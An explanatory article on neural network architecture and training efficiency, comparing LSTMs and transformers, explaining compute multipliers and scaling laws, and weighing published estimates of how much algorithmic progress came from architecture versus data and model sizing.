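# Neural Network Architecture and AI Efficiency: Does the Next Large Gain Require a New Architecture?

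## What is an architecture, and how is its efficiency measured?

A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another through a long series of simple operations, mostly multiplications and additions. Its architecture determines which operations it performs, in what order and on what inputs. Most current language models descend from the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text word by word, and the change remains the largest measured gain in the efficiency of language-model training. In March 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, bet that another architecture with an equally large gain is still to be found. Others in the field expect the next big gains in efficiency to come from better data and training methods. Deciding between these views requires a practical way to separate architecture from everything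 else that goes into a model, and a unit for measuring the gains.

### Parameters, training and loss

Apertus 70B, the larger of two versions of a publicly funded Swiss language model, is a convenient running example because *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) documents the model in detail, including the experiments that failed. The model receives text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of 131,072. It represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers and passes these lists through 80 layers, which are blocks of operations applied one after another. In each layer, an operation called attention weighs earlier tokens and draws information from them, and then a second group of operations transforms each token's list separately. The layers do most of this by multiplying the lists by parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what the model has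 learned, of which Apertus 70B has about 70 billion. After the last layer, the model outputs an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of the probability that it comes next.

Training sets the parameters, which start out random. The model predicts each next token in a passage of real text, and the loss measures its average error. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. This is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. A model that spread its guess evenly over the Apertus vocabulary would have a loss of 11.8. An algorithm called the optimiser then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Apertus 70B went through about 1.1 million such steps and 15 trillion tokens. Using the finished model is called inference, during which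 the parameters stay fixed and the model produces text one token at a time.

### Architecture and the rest of the recipe

The architecture of Apertus 70B consists of its layers, their widths and the operations inside them. Its developers chose the rest of the training setup separately. The training data consist of code and text in 1,811 languages. The optimiser, AdEMAMix, uses a longer record of past steps than the standard choice, AdamW. The training schedule increases the size of the steps at the start, holds it level for most of the run and reduces it at the end. Hardware code spreads the arithmetic across up to 4,096 GPUs, the processors used to train most large models.

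Small trials show how easy it is to confuse the effects of these ingredients. On test models of 1.5 billion parameters, Hernández-Cano and colleagues started from a loss of 2.037. A new optimiser brought it to 2.002. A new activation function, the simple curve that a layer applies to its numbers between multiplications, brought it to 1.997. The activation function is part of the architecture and the optimiser is not, but nobody could tell that from the losses. They then combined the successful changes in one model of 3 billion parameters, which matched the baseline's training loss with 30–40% fewer tokens. That saving came from the changes together and can't be attributed to any one of them.

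Architecture is also hard to separate in principle from the rest of the training recipe, because an optimiser that suits one architecture may suit another less well. *OmniOpt* (2026) ranks optimisers separately on a transformer and three designs with a form of attention that needs less compute, and the optimiser Muon ranks higher on one of those three than on the transformer. A comparison that uses one fixed optimiser can therefore favour the architecture it suits. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats architecture and optimiser as one system, on the grounds that the same transformer can reach a very different solution under a different optimiser. Hardware-level code can also affect learning. When the Apertus team switched to an 8-bit number format late in training, throughput rose by about 26%, but after roughly 300 billion tokens the loss jumped and they switched back. The usual division still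 works if researchers tune the rest of the recipe for each architecture they compare.

### Five things called efficiency

An efficient model reaches a given quality with few resources, and there are at least five kinds of resource to measure. One is compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

| Efficiency in | What counts as cost | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
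| Training compute | FLOP in the whole training run | 6.74 × 10²⁴ |
| Data | Tokens in training | 15 trillion |
| Parameters | Numbers to store | 70 billion |
| Running | FLOP and memory reads per token | About 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| Energy and time | Electricity, processor-hours | About 5 GWh, 6 million GPU-hours |

The figure for running a model follows from a rule in *Inference economics of language models* (2025) that each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. The processor must also fetch the parameters from memory, and on modern processors this is often what limits the speed.

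An architecture can be efficient by one measure and inefficient by another. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared the ordinary transformer with two variants. The Universal Transformer is a looped transformer, which passes its input through the same block of layers several times and so needs few parameters. It did well on quality per parameter but badly on quality per FLOP, because each pass takes as much arithmetic as a new set of layers would. The Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts, a network with many parallel sub-networks, of which only a few work on any one token. It looked poor per parameter but very good per FLOP. A paper that reported only one of these measures could therefore make either design look like the best of the three.

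*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) estimates, from a fitted formula, that a model of 410 million parameters that loops through its block four times performs like an ordinary model of 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model of 1 billion. Compared with the 580-million-parameter model, the looped model has 29% fewer parameters but needs roughly 70% more training compute. That might be a fair tradeoff on a phone with little memory, but it is a bad one for a developer short of compute.

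Data and parameters also trade off against each other. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that larger models reach the same loss on fewer tokens. Running time depends on a model's shape as well, because layers must run one after another while the operations inside a wide layer can run in parallel. Dehghani and colleagues compared a deep image model with a wide one that had a similar parameter count and FLOP. The deep model was clearly more efficient by those two measures, but its advantage was no longer clear when they measured running time.

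A recent experiment with AI research agents shows the same tensions between measures. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had agents improve a small language model on nine efficiency measures, each time with a minimum standard of quality. Agents that aimed for fewer parameters arrived at the looped transformer, and one version stored a single block and ran it eight times. A new search that started from a parameter-saving program and aimed to reduce training time cut the time to reach the quality standard by 21.1% but raised the parameter count by 24.6%. Improving one measure does not always worsen another, though. Another search that began from the same kind of program cut FLOP per token by a third without changing the parameter count.

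Research on the pace of AI progress mostly counts training compute. One attraction is practical: two published numbers are enough to estimate it.

### Training compute from two numbers

The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derive the 6 as follows. To make a prediction, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOP per token. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again, another 4N. For Apertus 70B the formula gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers' own detailed count is about 7% higher. Part of the difference is attention, which compares tokens with one another in arithmetic that involves no parameters. By the fuller formula in Kaplan and colleagues' paper, this adds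 about 4% at the 4,096-token passages on which Apertus trained.

For a mixture of experts, N has to be the number of active parameters, those used to process a given token. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists the open model Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters in total, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. Its training therefore took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the 1.7 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model with one-fiftieth as many total parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from AI training, adds a correction for the computation used to choose the experts. In a looped transformer, the shared parameters are used again on every pass, so N has to count them once for each pass.

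### The scaling curve and the compute multiplier

More compute lowers loss at a strikingly regular rate. Kaplan and colleagues fitted simple curves to that relation in 2020, and later work usually adds a floor below which loss cannot go:

L(C) = E + A(C/C₀)^(−γ)

Here L(C) is the loss that a method reaches with training compute C, assuming the compute is split sensibly between parameters and tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even for a perfect reader because text is partly unpredictable. It depends on the data, so it should be the same for every model. The loss above the floor is called the reducible loss. A is the reducible loss at a reference amount of compute, C₀, and the scaling exponent γ sets how fast the reducible loss falls as compute grows.

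Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted this curve to small transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters. They put E at 1.9 and γ at 0.093. If C₀ is 10¹⁶ FLOP, A is about 2.8 and the total loss at C₀ is 4.7. Ten times the compute lowers the reducible part to about 2.3. Returns diminish so sharply that, at γ = 0.1, halving the reducible loss takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times the compute.

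A modest improvement in loss can therefore be equivalent to a large increase in compute, and the compute multiplier measures how large. Suppose that an old method with compute C and a new method with compute C/f(C) reach the same loss. Then f(C) is the new method's compute multiplier at C. If it is 3, the new method needs a third of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues write the multiplier as a function of C because it may vary with the compute budget. It may also be undefined at some budgets, for example where one method's loss has levelled off above the loss that the other has reached. Their "method" includes everything except compute, such as the optimiser and data split, so the multiplier measures the effect of an architecture only if the rest of the recipe is equally good for both methods.

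Suppose a new design cuts reducible loss by 5% at every compute budget, and γ = 0.1. To match it, the old design needs k times the compute, where k^(−0.1) = 0.95, so k = 0.95^(−10) ≈ 1.67. Equivalently, the new design reaches the same loss with about 60% of the compute. The result doesn't depend on A or C, so the multiplier is the same for a student project and for the largest training run. It does depend heavily on γ. With the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the same 5% cut gives a multiplier of 1.74. With 0.154, a value they cite from 2022 work by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues that used different data and a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the multiplier is only 1.40.

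Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, distinguishes two kinds of gain on a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis. A constant gain shifts the old method's line sideways, so the new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. The other kind changes the line's slope. If the new line is steeper, the new method's advantage grows with the compute budget. Small experiments then understate the method's value, and may even make it look worse than the old one, because a steeper line can start out lower. Gundlach and colleagues found this kind of change between the LSTM and the transformer, but hardly any among the later refinements to the transformer that they tested.

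A multiplier from a single point can also mislead when a program has been tuned for short runs. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, one program reached a certain quality after 30 minutes of training with 43.3% fewer tokens than the reference program, but by the end of an hour the reference was ahead. The agents had tuned the program for ten-minute runs, and its schedule had reduced the size of the training steps to almost zero before the half hour.

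### What loss leaves out

Loss is a useful measure because it changes smoothly and because, as Kaplan and colleagues found, a model's loss on unfamiliar kinds of text tracks its loss on text like its training data, with a roughly constant gap. But two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text with the same tokenizer. For example, a larger vocabulary makes tokens longer and raises the loss on each, so Chen and colleagues measure error per byte of text.

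Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of skill and knowledge, can rise without a matching fall in loss, because developers can choose data that resemble the tasks they care about or train the model further after its main training. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, does substantially better than the much older GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, for the same training compute. Some of any such gain may come from preparing the model for the test, so Epoch AI slightly discounts benchmark-based estimates. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, brought a benefit equal to using ten times the pretraining compute, though they cost much more to run. A comparison of pretraining losses would miss all these gains.

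Reliability is even harder to see in an average. If the loss on one token in a thousand rises by 5, the average rises by only 0.005, though that token may be the digit that makes a calculation wrong. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, general-purpose models can excel in complex settings and still fail at simple tasks such as counting objects.

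Many of these measurements don't cover long inputs. Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of 128 tokens, less than a page of text. Apertus did nearly all its training at 4,096 tokens and was extended to 65,536 only afterwards. A loss averaged over short passages doesn't measure whether a model can use a fact from 50,000 tokens earlier, or how much compute that would take. While the Apertus team extended the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, each GPU processed about 6,150 tokens a second at the shortest of the new lengths and about 1,800 at the longest, though the team also divided the work among GPUs differently at each stage. For Apertus 70B, the attention arithmetic that 6ND ignores grows from 4% of the estimate to about 60% at 65,536 tokens.

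## Why did transformers overtake LSTMs, and how much compute did they save?

LSTMs and transformers both predict the next token from the tokens before it, but they store those earlier tokens differently. An LSTM compresses them into a fixed-size memory, which it rewrites at every token. A transformer keeps a separate record of each token and can use all of them at once. The transformer's approach suits modern processors better and loses less information over long passages. Transformers also reach the same loss with less compute than LSTMs, by a factor that seems to grow with the size of the training run.

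### How an LSTM updates its memory

The LSTM dates from 1997. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads a text one token at a time and feeds its own last output back in at each step. An LSTM layer carries two lists of numbers from token to token: its memory, c, and its output, h. When token t arrives as a list of numbers xₜ, the layer combines it with the previous output hₜ₋₁ to compute three gates, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that control what enters and leaves the memory. Klaus Greff and colleagues set out the equations in *LSTM* (2015), a comparison of versions of the design. Leaving aside some optional connections from the memory to the gates, each gate has the form

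gate = σ(W xₜ + R hₜ₋₁ + b)

W, R and b are parameters, different for each gate, and the function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A fourth calculation of the same form produces the candidate zₜ, the new content that the layer might store. It uses the function tanh, which gives numbers between −1 and 1. The update itself takes two lines:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

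The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The forget gate f sets how much of each old entry is kept, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory the layer passes on to the rest of the network. Suppose one memory entry is 0.80, and for the next token the forget gate is 0.95, the input gate 0.10 and the candidate −0.50. The new entry is 0.95 × 0.80 − 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.71. With an output gate of 0.5, the layer passes on 0.5 × tanh(0.71), or about 0.31. The layer repeats this calculation for each token in turn.

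This design solved a problem in training earlier recurrent networks. The error signal from a late token has to pass back through every step before it, and in those networks it tended to fade to nothing or grow out of control. According to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015), the memory's direct link from one step to the next lets the signal cross many steps intact. But the memory doesn't grow with the text, so an LSTM layer with 384 memory entries has to fit whatever it retains into 384 numbers, whether it has read ten tokens or ten thousand.

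### How attention retrieves earlier tokens

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system. Attention already existed, mostly as an addition to recurrent networks, and the transformer used it without the recurrent network.

An attention layer multiplies each token's list of numbers by three separate sets of parameters, which gives three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful at that position, the key describes what a token has to offer, and the value holds the content to pass on. To update a token, the layer compares its query with the key of every token up to and including itself, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It divides each of these scores by a constant. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of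 each score and divides by the total, so that the scores become positive weights that add up to 1. The layer's output for the token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens together, this is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ) V

where Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the number of entries in a key. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is mostly the first token's value.

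Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores in a useful range. A score is a sum of dₖ products, so its typical size grows with √dₖ. Vaswani and colleagues used keys of 64 entries, so a typical score before division is about 8 if the entries vary around zero with a variance of 1. At that size, softmax tends to give nearly all the weight to one token, and small changes to the parameters hardly alter the result, which leaves little signal for training. Each layer of their model ran eight of these calculations in parallel, with separate parameters, to pick up several kinds of relation between tokens. A weighted sum ignores word order, so they added numbers that encode each token's position to the numbers in its list.

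### Parallel training and direct access

During training the program already has the whole text, so a transformer layer can compute the queries, keys and values of every token at once, and then all the weighted sums at once. An LSTM layer can't start on token 500 until it has finished token 499. For a text of n tokens, Vaswani and colleagues count n sequential steps in a recurrent layer and a fixed number in an attention layer. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel, and a long chain of small steps leaves many of them idle. Developers can keep more of the units busy by training an LSTM on many passages at once, but memory limits how many passages fit, especially long ones. The larger of the 2017 transformers trained in 3.5 days on eight GPUs and beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German and French.

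Parallel training mainly saves time rather than arithmetic. A compute multiplier counts FLOP, so it leaves out the transformer's fuller use of processors. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, point out that estimates of the transformer's value may therefore be too low, since part of that value may lie in making much larger training runs practical. Transformers process tokens in parallel only during training and when reading a prompt. They generate text one token at a time, as LSTMs do.

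The other advantage is direct access to distant tokens. If token 500 depends on token 1, an LSTM has to carry the information through 499 updates. With a forget gate of 0.99 at every step, less than 1% of the original entry would remain. An attention layer connects any two tokens in a single step, and corrections during training pass back through that same step. However, attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length. This mattered little in 2017, because an attention layer needs less arithmetic than a recurrent one when the number of tokens in the text is smaller than the number of values representing each token, which is true of most single sentences.

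Kaplan and colleagues saw the effect of direct access to earlier tokens in 2020, when they trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text in passages of 1,024 tokens. At equal parameter counts, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens, where there was more earlier text to use. Both architectures use each parameter about once per token, so equal parameter counts mean roughly equal arithmetic, and a difference in compute is unlikely to explain the gap.

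### The saving in a controlled experiment

Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute saving by training both architectures at many sizes. They compared small transformers, of up to 29 million parameters, with LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. They trained both on the same collection of web pages with the same tokenizer, in sequences of 128 tokens, with 40 training tokens per parameter. For the LSTM, they started from the settings in a 2017 study by Gábor Melis and colleagues, which had produced some of the best LSTM language models of the time. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, separately for each architecture. To do this, they tried eight values at each of eleven model widths in short runs, then fitted a formula for the best rate at any size.

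They then took the lowest loss that each architecture reached at each compute budget from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards and fitted a scaling law to those losses, using an irreducible loss of 1.9 for both architectures. The scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. At those rates, halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times the compute for an LSTM and about 1,700 times for a transformer. When the team put older versions of four components back into the transformer, its exponent was still 0.089, so the newer versions explain little of the difference.

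The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. These are all weak models. With the irreducible loss added back, the two losses are 5.3 and 4.4, which means the models gave the correct token a typical probability of 0.5% and 1.2%, respectively.

The growth of the multiplier follows directly from the two exponents. Let C_L and C_T be the compute that the LSTM and the transformer need for the same loss. Then

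A_L C_L^(−0.067) = A_T C_T^(−0.093)

where A_L and A_T are constants from the two fits. Solving for C_L makes it proportional to C_T^1.39, so the multiplier C_L/C_T grows as C_T^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes the saving about 2.4 times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to the compute budgets of real models. They estimate that transformers needed about 77 times less compute than LSTMs at the scale of leading models in 2017, and 352 times less at the scale of those in 2023. The 2023 figure is for a transformer with 2017-style components that follows the 2020 advice of Kaplan and colleagues on dividing compute between parameters and data, which later work improved on. It therefore leaves out most of what developers have since added to the transformer. Many secondary sources, including Epoch AI's newsletter, quote larger figures from the paper's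 November 2025 version.

### Other estimates of the saving

Other researchers have used published results instead of new training runs. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores of 230 language models. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, 2020) and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compared the training compute of translation systems. Their estimates of the compute savings range from 9-fold to 61-fold, largely because they compare the transformer with different baselines.

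| Estimate | Transformer compared with | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Seq2Seq, an LSTM translation system from 2014 | 61 |
| Hernandez and Brown | GNMT, an LSTM translation system from 2016 | 9 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Ensembles of convolutional translation networks | 20–50 |
| Ho and colleagues | 127 language models, mostly recurrent | 9.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | One-layer LSTM language models | 7.9–29 |

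Gundlach and colleagues contrast their small-scale result with a 60-fold gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues. That figure comes from Hernandez and Brown, whose 61-fold gain Ho and colleagues quote as an example. It covers three years in which translation systems also improved in other ways. The saving is 9-fold when the transformer is compared with GNMT, Google's system from the year before. GNMT already combined LSTMs with attention, so the 9-fold figure mostly measures the gain from dropping recurrence and building the whole network around attention.

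The range of 20 to 50 is a poor measure of how much compute transformers saved over LSTMs. Sanderson and colleagues took it from the table of training compute in the 2017 transformer paper, comparing transformers with ensembles, which are groups of networks that produce a translation together. These ensembles were made of convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring words and, unlike LSTMs, are not recurrent. In the same table, each ensemble took eight times as much compute as a single network of its kind. Compared with the single networks, the saving falls to about 3 times for German and 6.5 times for French. These are minimum figures because the transformers also translated better.

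Ho and colleagues estimate the compute saving at 9.6 times, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.3 to 34.5. They found that transformers had 5.4% lower loss than older designs, other things being equal. This small drop translates into a large compute saving because their fitted loss curve has no floor and is very flat, with an effective exponent of about 0.025. Their main model gives transformers and older designs the same exponents, so it can't show whether the saving grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues say it does. Versions that let the exponents vary fitted the data about as well, which suggests that the published results can't settle the question.

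### How far can the curves be extended?

The main objection to the figures of 77 and 352 is that they describe compute budgets far larger than those used in the experiments. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic because it runs from under 10¹⁸ FLOP to about 10²³, and warns against relying on one paper. Even the figure of 29 may rest partly on extrapolation. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, but the fitted curve reaches a reducible loss of 2.5 only at several times that amount.

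Small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the estimate when it is extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on their estimate of a 3,360-fold gain from all the innovations they tallied up to 2023, including the switch from LSTMs. When they widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A 25% change in the gap is only 0.0065, while a careful study of transformer scaling that they cite found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106, depending on the set-up. Some of that variation would affect both architectures equally and cancel out, but not necessarily all of it.

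The floor matters much less, since values from 1.6 to 2.2 hardly change the exponents. There is also little scatter around the fitted lines. According to the paper, the larger errors probably come from tuning and data.

Tuning is a serious worry, because researchers have spent years finding good settings for transformers and far less time on LSTMs at this kind of scale. A single setting can matter a lot. The 2017 recipe included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to stop it from memorising a small dataset. When the team removed it in one check, a small LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, that drop is equivalent to using about eight times the compute, as much as the whole gap measured between the architectures at the smaller scale. The team fixed this problem, but there could be others. The learning-rate trials stopped at a width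 of 256, so the widest LSTMs, at up to 384, used rates from an extrapolated formula. The LSTM's training corrections also travelled back only 32 tokens at a time, a setting from the 2017 recipe, while the transformer's could span all 128.

If a better recipe helped LSTMs of every size by the same factor, the compute saving from transformers would be smaller but would still grow with compute. The saving would stop growing only if the recipe helped large LSTMs more than small ones.

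Depth might be an improvement of that kind. The main LSTMs all had one layer, whereas the transformers gained layers as they grew wider. Gundlach and colleagues reply that earlier work found one layer best for LSTMs of about 10 million parameters, and that in their own tests two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size and had a lower exponent. This is a good answer for the sizes they trained, but it is less convincing at 10²³ FLOP, where nobody would build a single-layer LSTM.

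The paper argues that its transformer exponent agrees with other studies and that its models are nearly as large as those in the papers that first explored many of these methods. It accepts that a "golden" set of LSTM settings could narrow the gap or change its slope, and it cites a precedent. Researchers long thought that SGD, a simple optimiser, was inherently worse for transformers than the standard one, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with the right settings.

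There is little outside evidence on the slope, and it is mixed. Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol's *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) compared the two architectures on speech and also found a steeper curve for the transformer, with an exponent of 0.197 against 0.167, though the LSTM was better at small sizes. Those exponents imply a saving that grows about 1.5 times with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 2.4 times in the language experiment. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found little difference in how transformers and mixed LSTM-transformer models improve with more data. The estimated 77-fold saving at 2017 compute is also much larger than the ninefold saving that Hernandez and Brown found in translation over an LSTM system of that period. But that system also had attention, and it worked on sentences, where long-range access matters less.

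The true figure could be higher for longer text. If LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues found, sequences of 128 tokens leave out much of the transformer's advantage. Ho and colleagues make the same point about their own estimate, which doesn't control for length.

There is therefore strong evidence for a saving of roughly 8 times at small scale. The saving is probably larger at greater scale, but the figure of 352 times is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. That figure also applies only to the LSTM as it stood before 2018, not to recurrent networks in general. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern descendant of the LSTM reaches a lower training loss than transformers for the same compute.

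## How much of the progress since the transformer has come from architecture?

By most estimates, architectural changes since the transformer have together cut the compute needed for a given result by less than a factor of ten. That is a small part of the 22,000-fold saving that the best-known study of algorithmic progress credits to algorithms. Much of the rest seems to come from better data, a better balance between model size and data, and the transformer itself, whose advantage over the older LSTM probably grew as developers spent more on training.

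### Two historical estimates

In image recognition, most of the gain in efficiency came from architecture. Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the network that started the field's boom in 2012, on the same collection of pictures. To match it, a network had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. EfficientNet, a design from 2019, did this with 44 times less compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. It made 22 times fewer passes through the pictures and used half the arithmetic on each pass.

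The dataset stayed the same, so none of this gain came from better data. Hernandez and Brown credit sparser connections, rescaling the numbers inside the network, links that let information skip past a layer, automated searches for better designs, and networks of a more suitable size. Nearly all of these are architectural, but the pair did not measure most of them separately. The total also depends on how long the networks were trained. Stopping AlexNet's training after 62 passes through the data instead of 90 would have given almost the same accuracy and reduced the gain to 30-fold. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI found that the pace of progress measured in this way can vary about tenfold with the target accuracy, because old networks need only a little more compute to reach an easy target but may never reach a hard one.

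For language models, Ho and colleagues fitted one formula to published results from 2012 to 2023. In simplified form it is

L = A/(N e^(aY))^α + B/(D e^(bY))^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and Y the year, counted from a fixed start. The rates a and b describe how quickly models improve at using parameters and data, and the other letters are constants. On this model, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023 that adds up to a saving of about 22,000 times. Later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023, which is the span of the data.

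Nobody has directly observed a saving of that size. Ho and colleagues call the figure a naive extrapolation and point out that no two models in their data differ by even a factor of 10,000. Their formula treats everything apart from N and D as algorithmic progress, so it can't distinguish a better architecture from cleaner training text. They attribute about a fifth of the total to the transformer. That share is calculated on a logarithmic scale, as is usual for gains that multiply, so a 10-fold gain counts as half of a 100-fold one.

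*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more basic objection. The formula assumes that every laboratory has the same algorithms in a given year. But some laboratories have better methods than others, and they choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the formula attributes to data some of the improvement that came from methods, and so understates algorithmic progress. If better methods let laboratories use less data, the formula overstates it. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

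The published rate may be too high. The formula's estimated exponent on data is about 0.04, whereas experiments that keep the algorithms fixed find about 0.37. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Taken literally, this correction would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years and shrink the reduction in compute over nine years from 22,000-fold to about 3-fold. Whitfill offers it only as a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues think the difference comes from the range of model sizes in their data. Anson Ho nevertheless called the criticism potentially devastating in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), but still believes that the compute needed falls several-fold each year, because other methods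 of estimation also give high rates.

### Measuring the components one by one

Gundlach and colleagues avoided these statistical problems by training their own models. They replaced the modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Older alternative | Compute multiplier |
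|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each operation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding, from 2017 | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer schedule for the size of training steps | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

Normalisation rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard size. The optimiser and the schedule are not part of the architecture.

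Together, these changes save less compute than their separate gains imply. The gains from changing the activation, normalisation, position encoding and schedule multiply to 3.55, but a transformer with all the older versions needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. With the switch from the LSTM included, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured saving was a factor of 7.9. The switch accounts for a factor of about 6 in both figures, so almost all of the shortfall comes from the later refinements.

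Gundlach and colleagues explain this by analogy with a car. A Model T engine would probably do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Similarly, putting one old component into a modern transformer understates how good that component was and overstates the value of its replacement. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7.

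The team then combined its results with estimates from other papers and extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller refinements | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

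The first two changes make up 88% of the total, and both save more at larger scales. The second-to-last row is the most relevant to progress since the transformer. It consists mainly of a twofold gain from mixture of experts, taken from earlier studies, and the 1.33-fold gain from the refinements. Everything after the switch from the LSTM adds up to a gain of about 9.6-fold, and the larger factor in that gain, 3.7, is not architectural.

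All these totals are rough. Besides the doubts about extrapolating the LSTM's curve, the reconstruction leaves out better data and tokenizers, and its total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 it was meant to explain. An earlier version, summarised in the 2026 ICML abstract, had a total of 6,930. The twofold gain for mixture of experts may also be too low, since Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites later estimates that are several times higher and grow with compute.

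### The correction to model size

The second row of that table is about how developers divide a compute budget. Since training compute is about 6ND, a developer can use the same budget to train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into parameters, with N growing in proportion to C^0.73 and D to C^0.27. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that N and D should grow at about the same rate. This is now called Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to demonstrate it.

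The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted shows what the mistake cost:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2020 rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. Its reducible loss is 0.53, of which 0.43 comes from the last term, the shortage of data. The best split of the same compute is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, which lowers the total reducible loss to 0.43. With this split, a developer can reach the older model's loss of 0.53 using 3.7 times less compute.

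The saving grows with the compute budget, to about 7 times at 10²³ FLOP by the same formula. Using a somewhat different calculation, Ho and colleagues estimate a saving of 1.75 times for a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and 4 times for Google's much larger PaLM. Developers seem to have followed the older advice, since GPT-3 and PaLM were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, close to what Kaplan and colleagues recommended. But Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which rule developers used for many other models, so the historical saving is partly an assumption.

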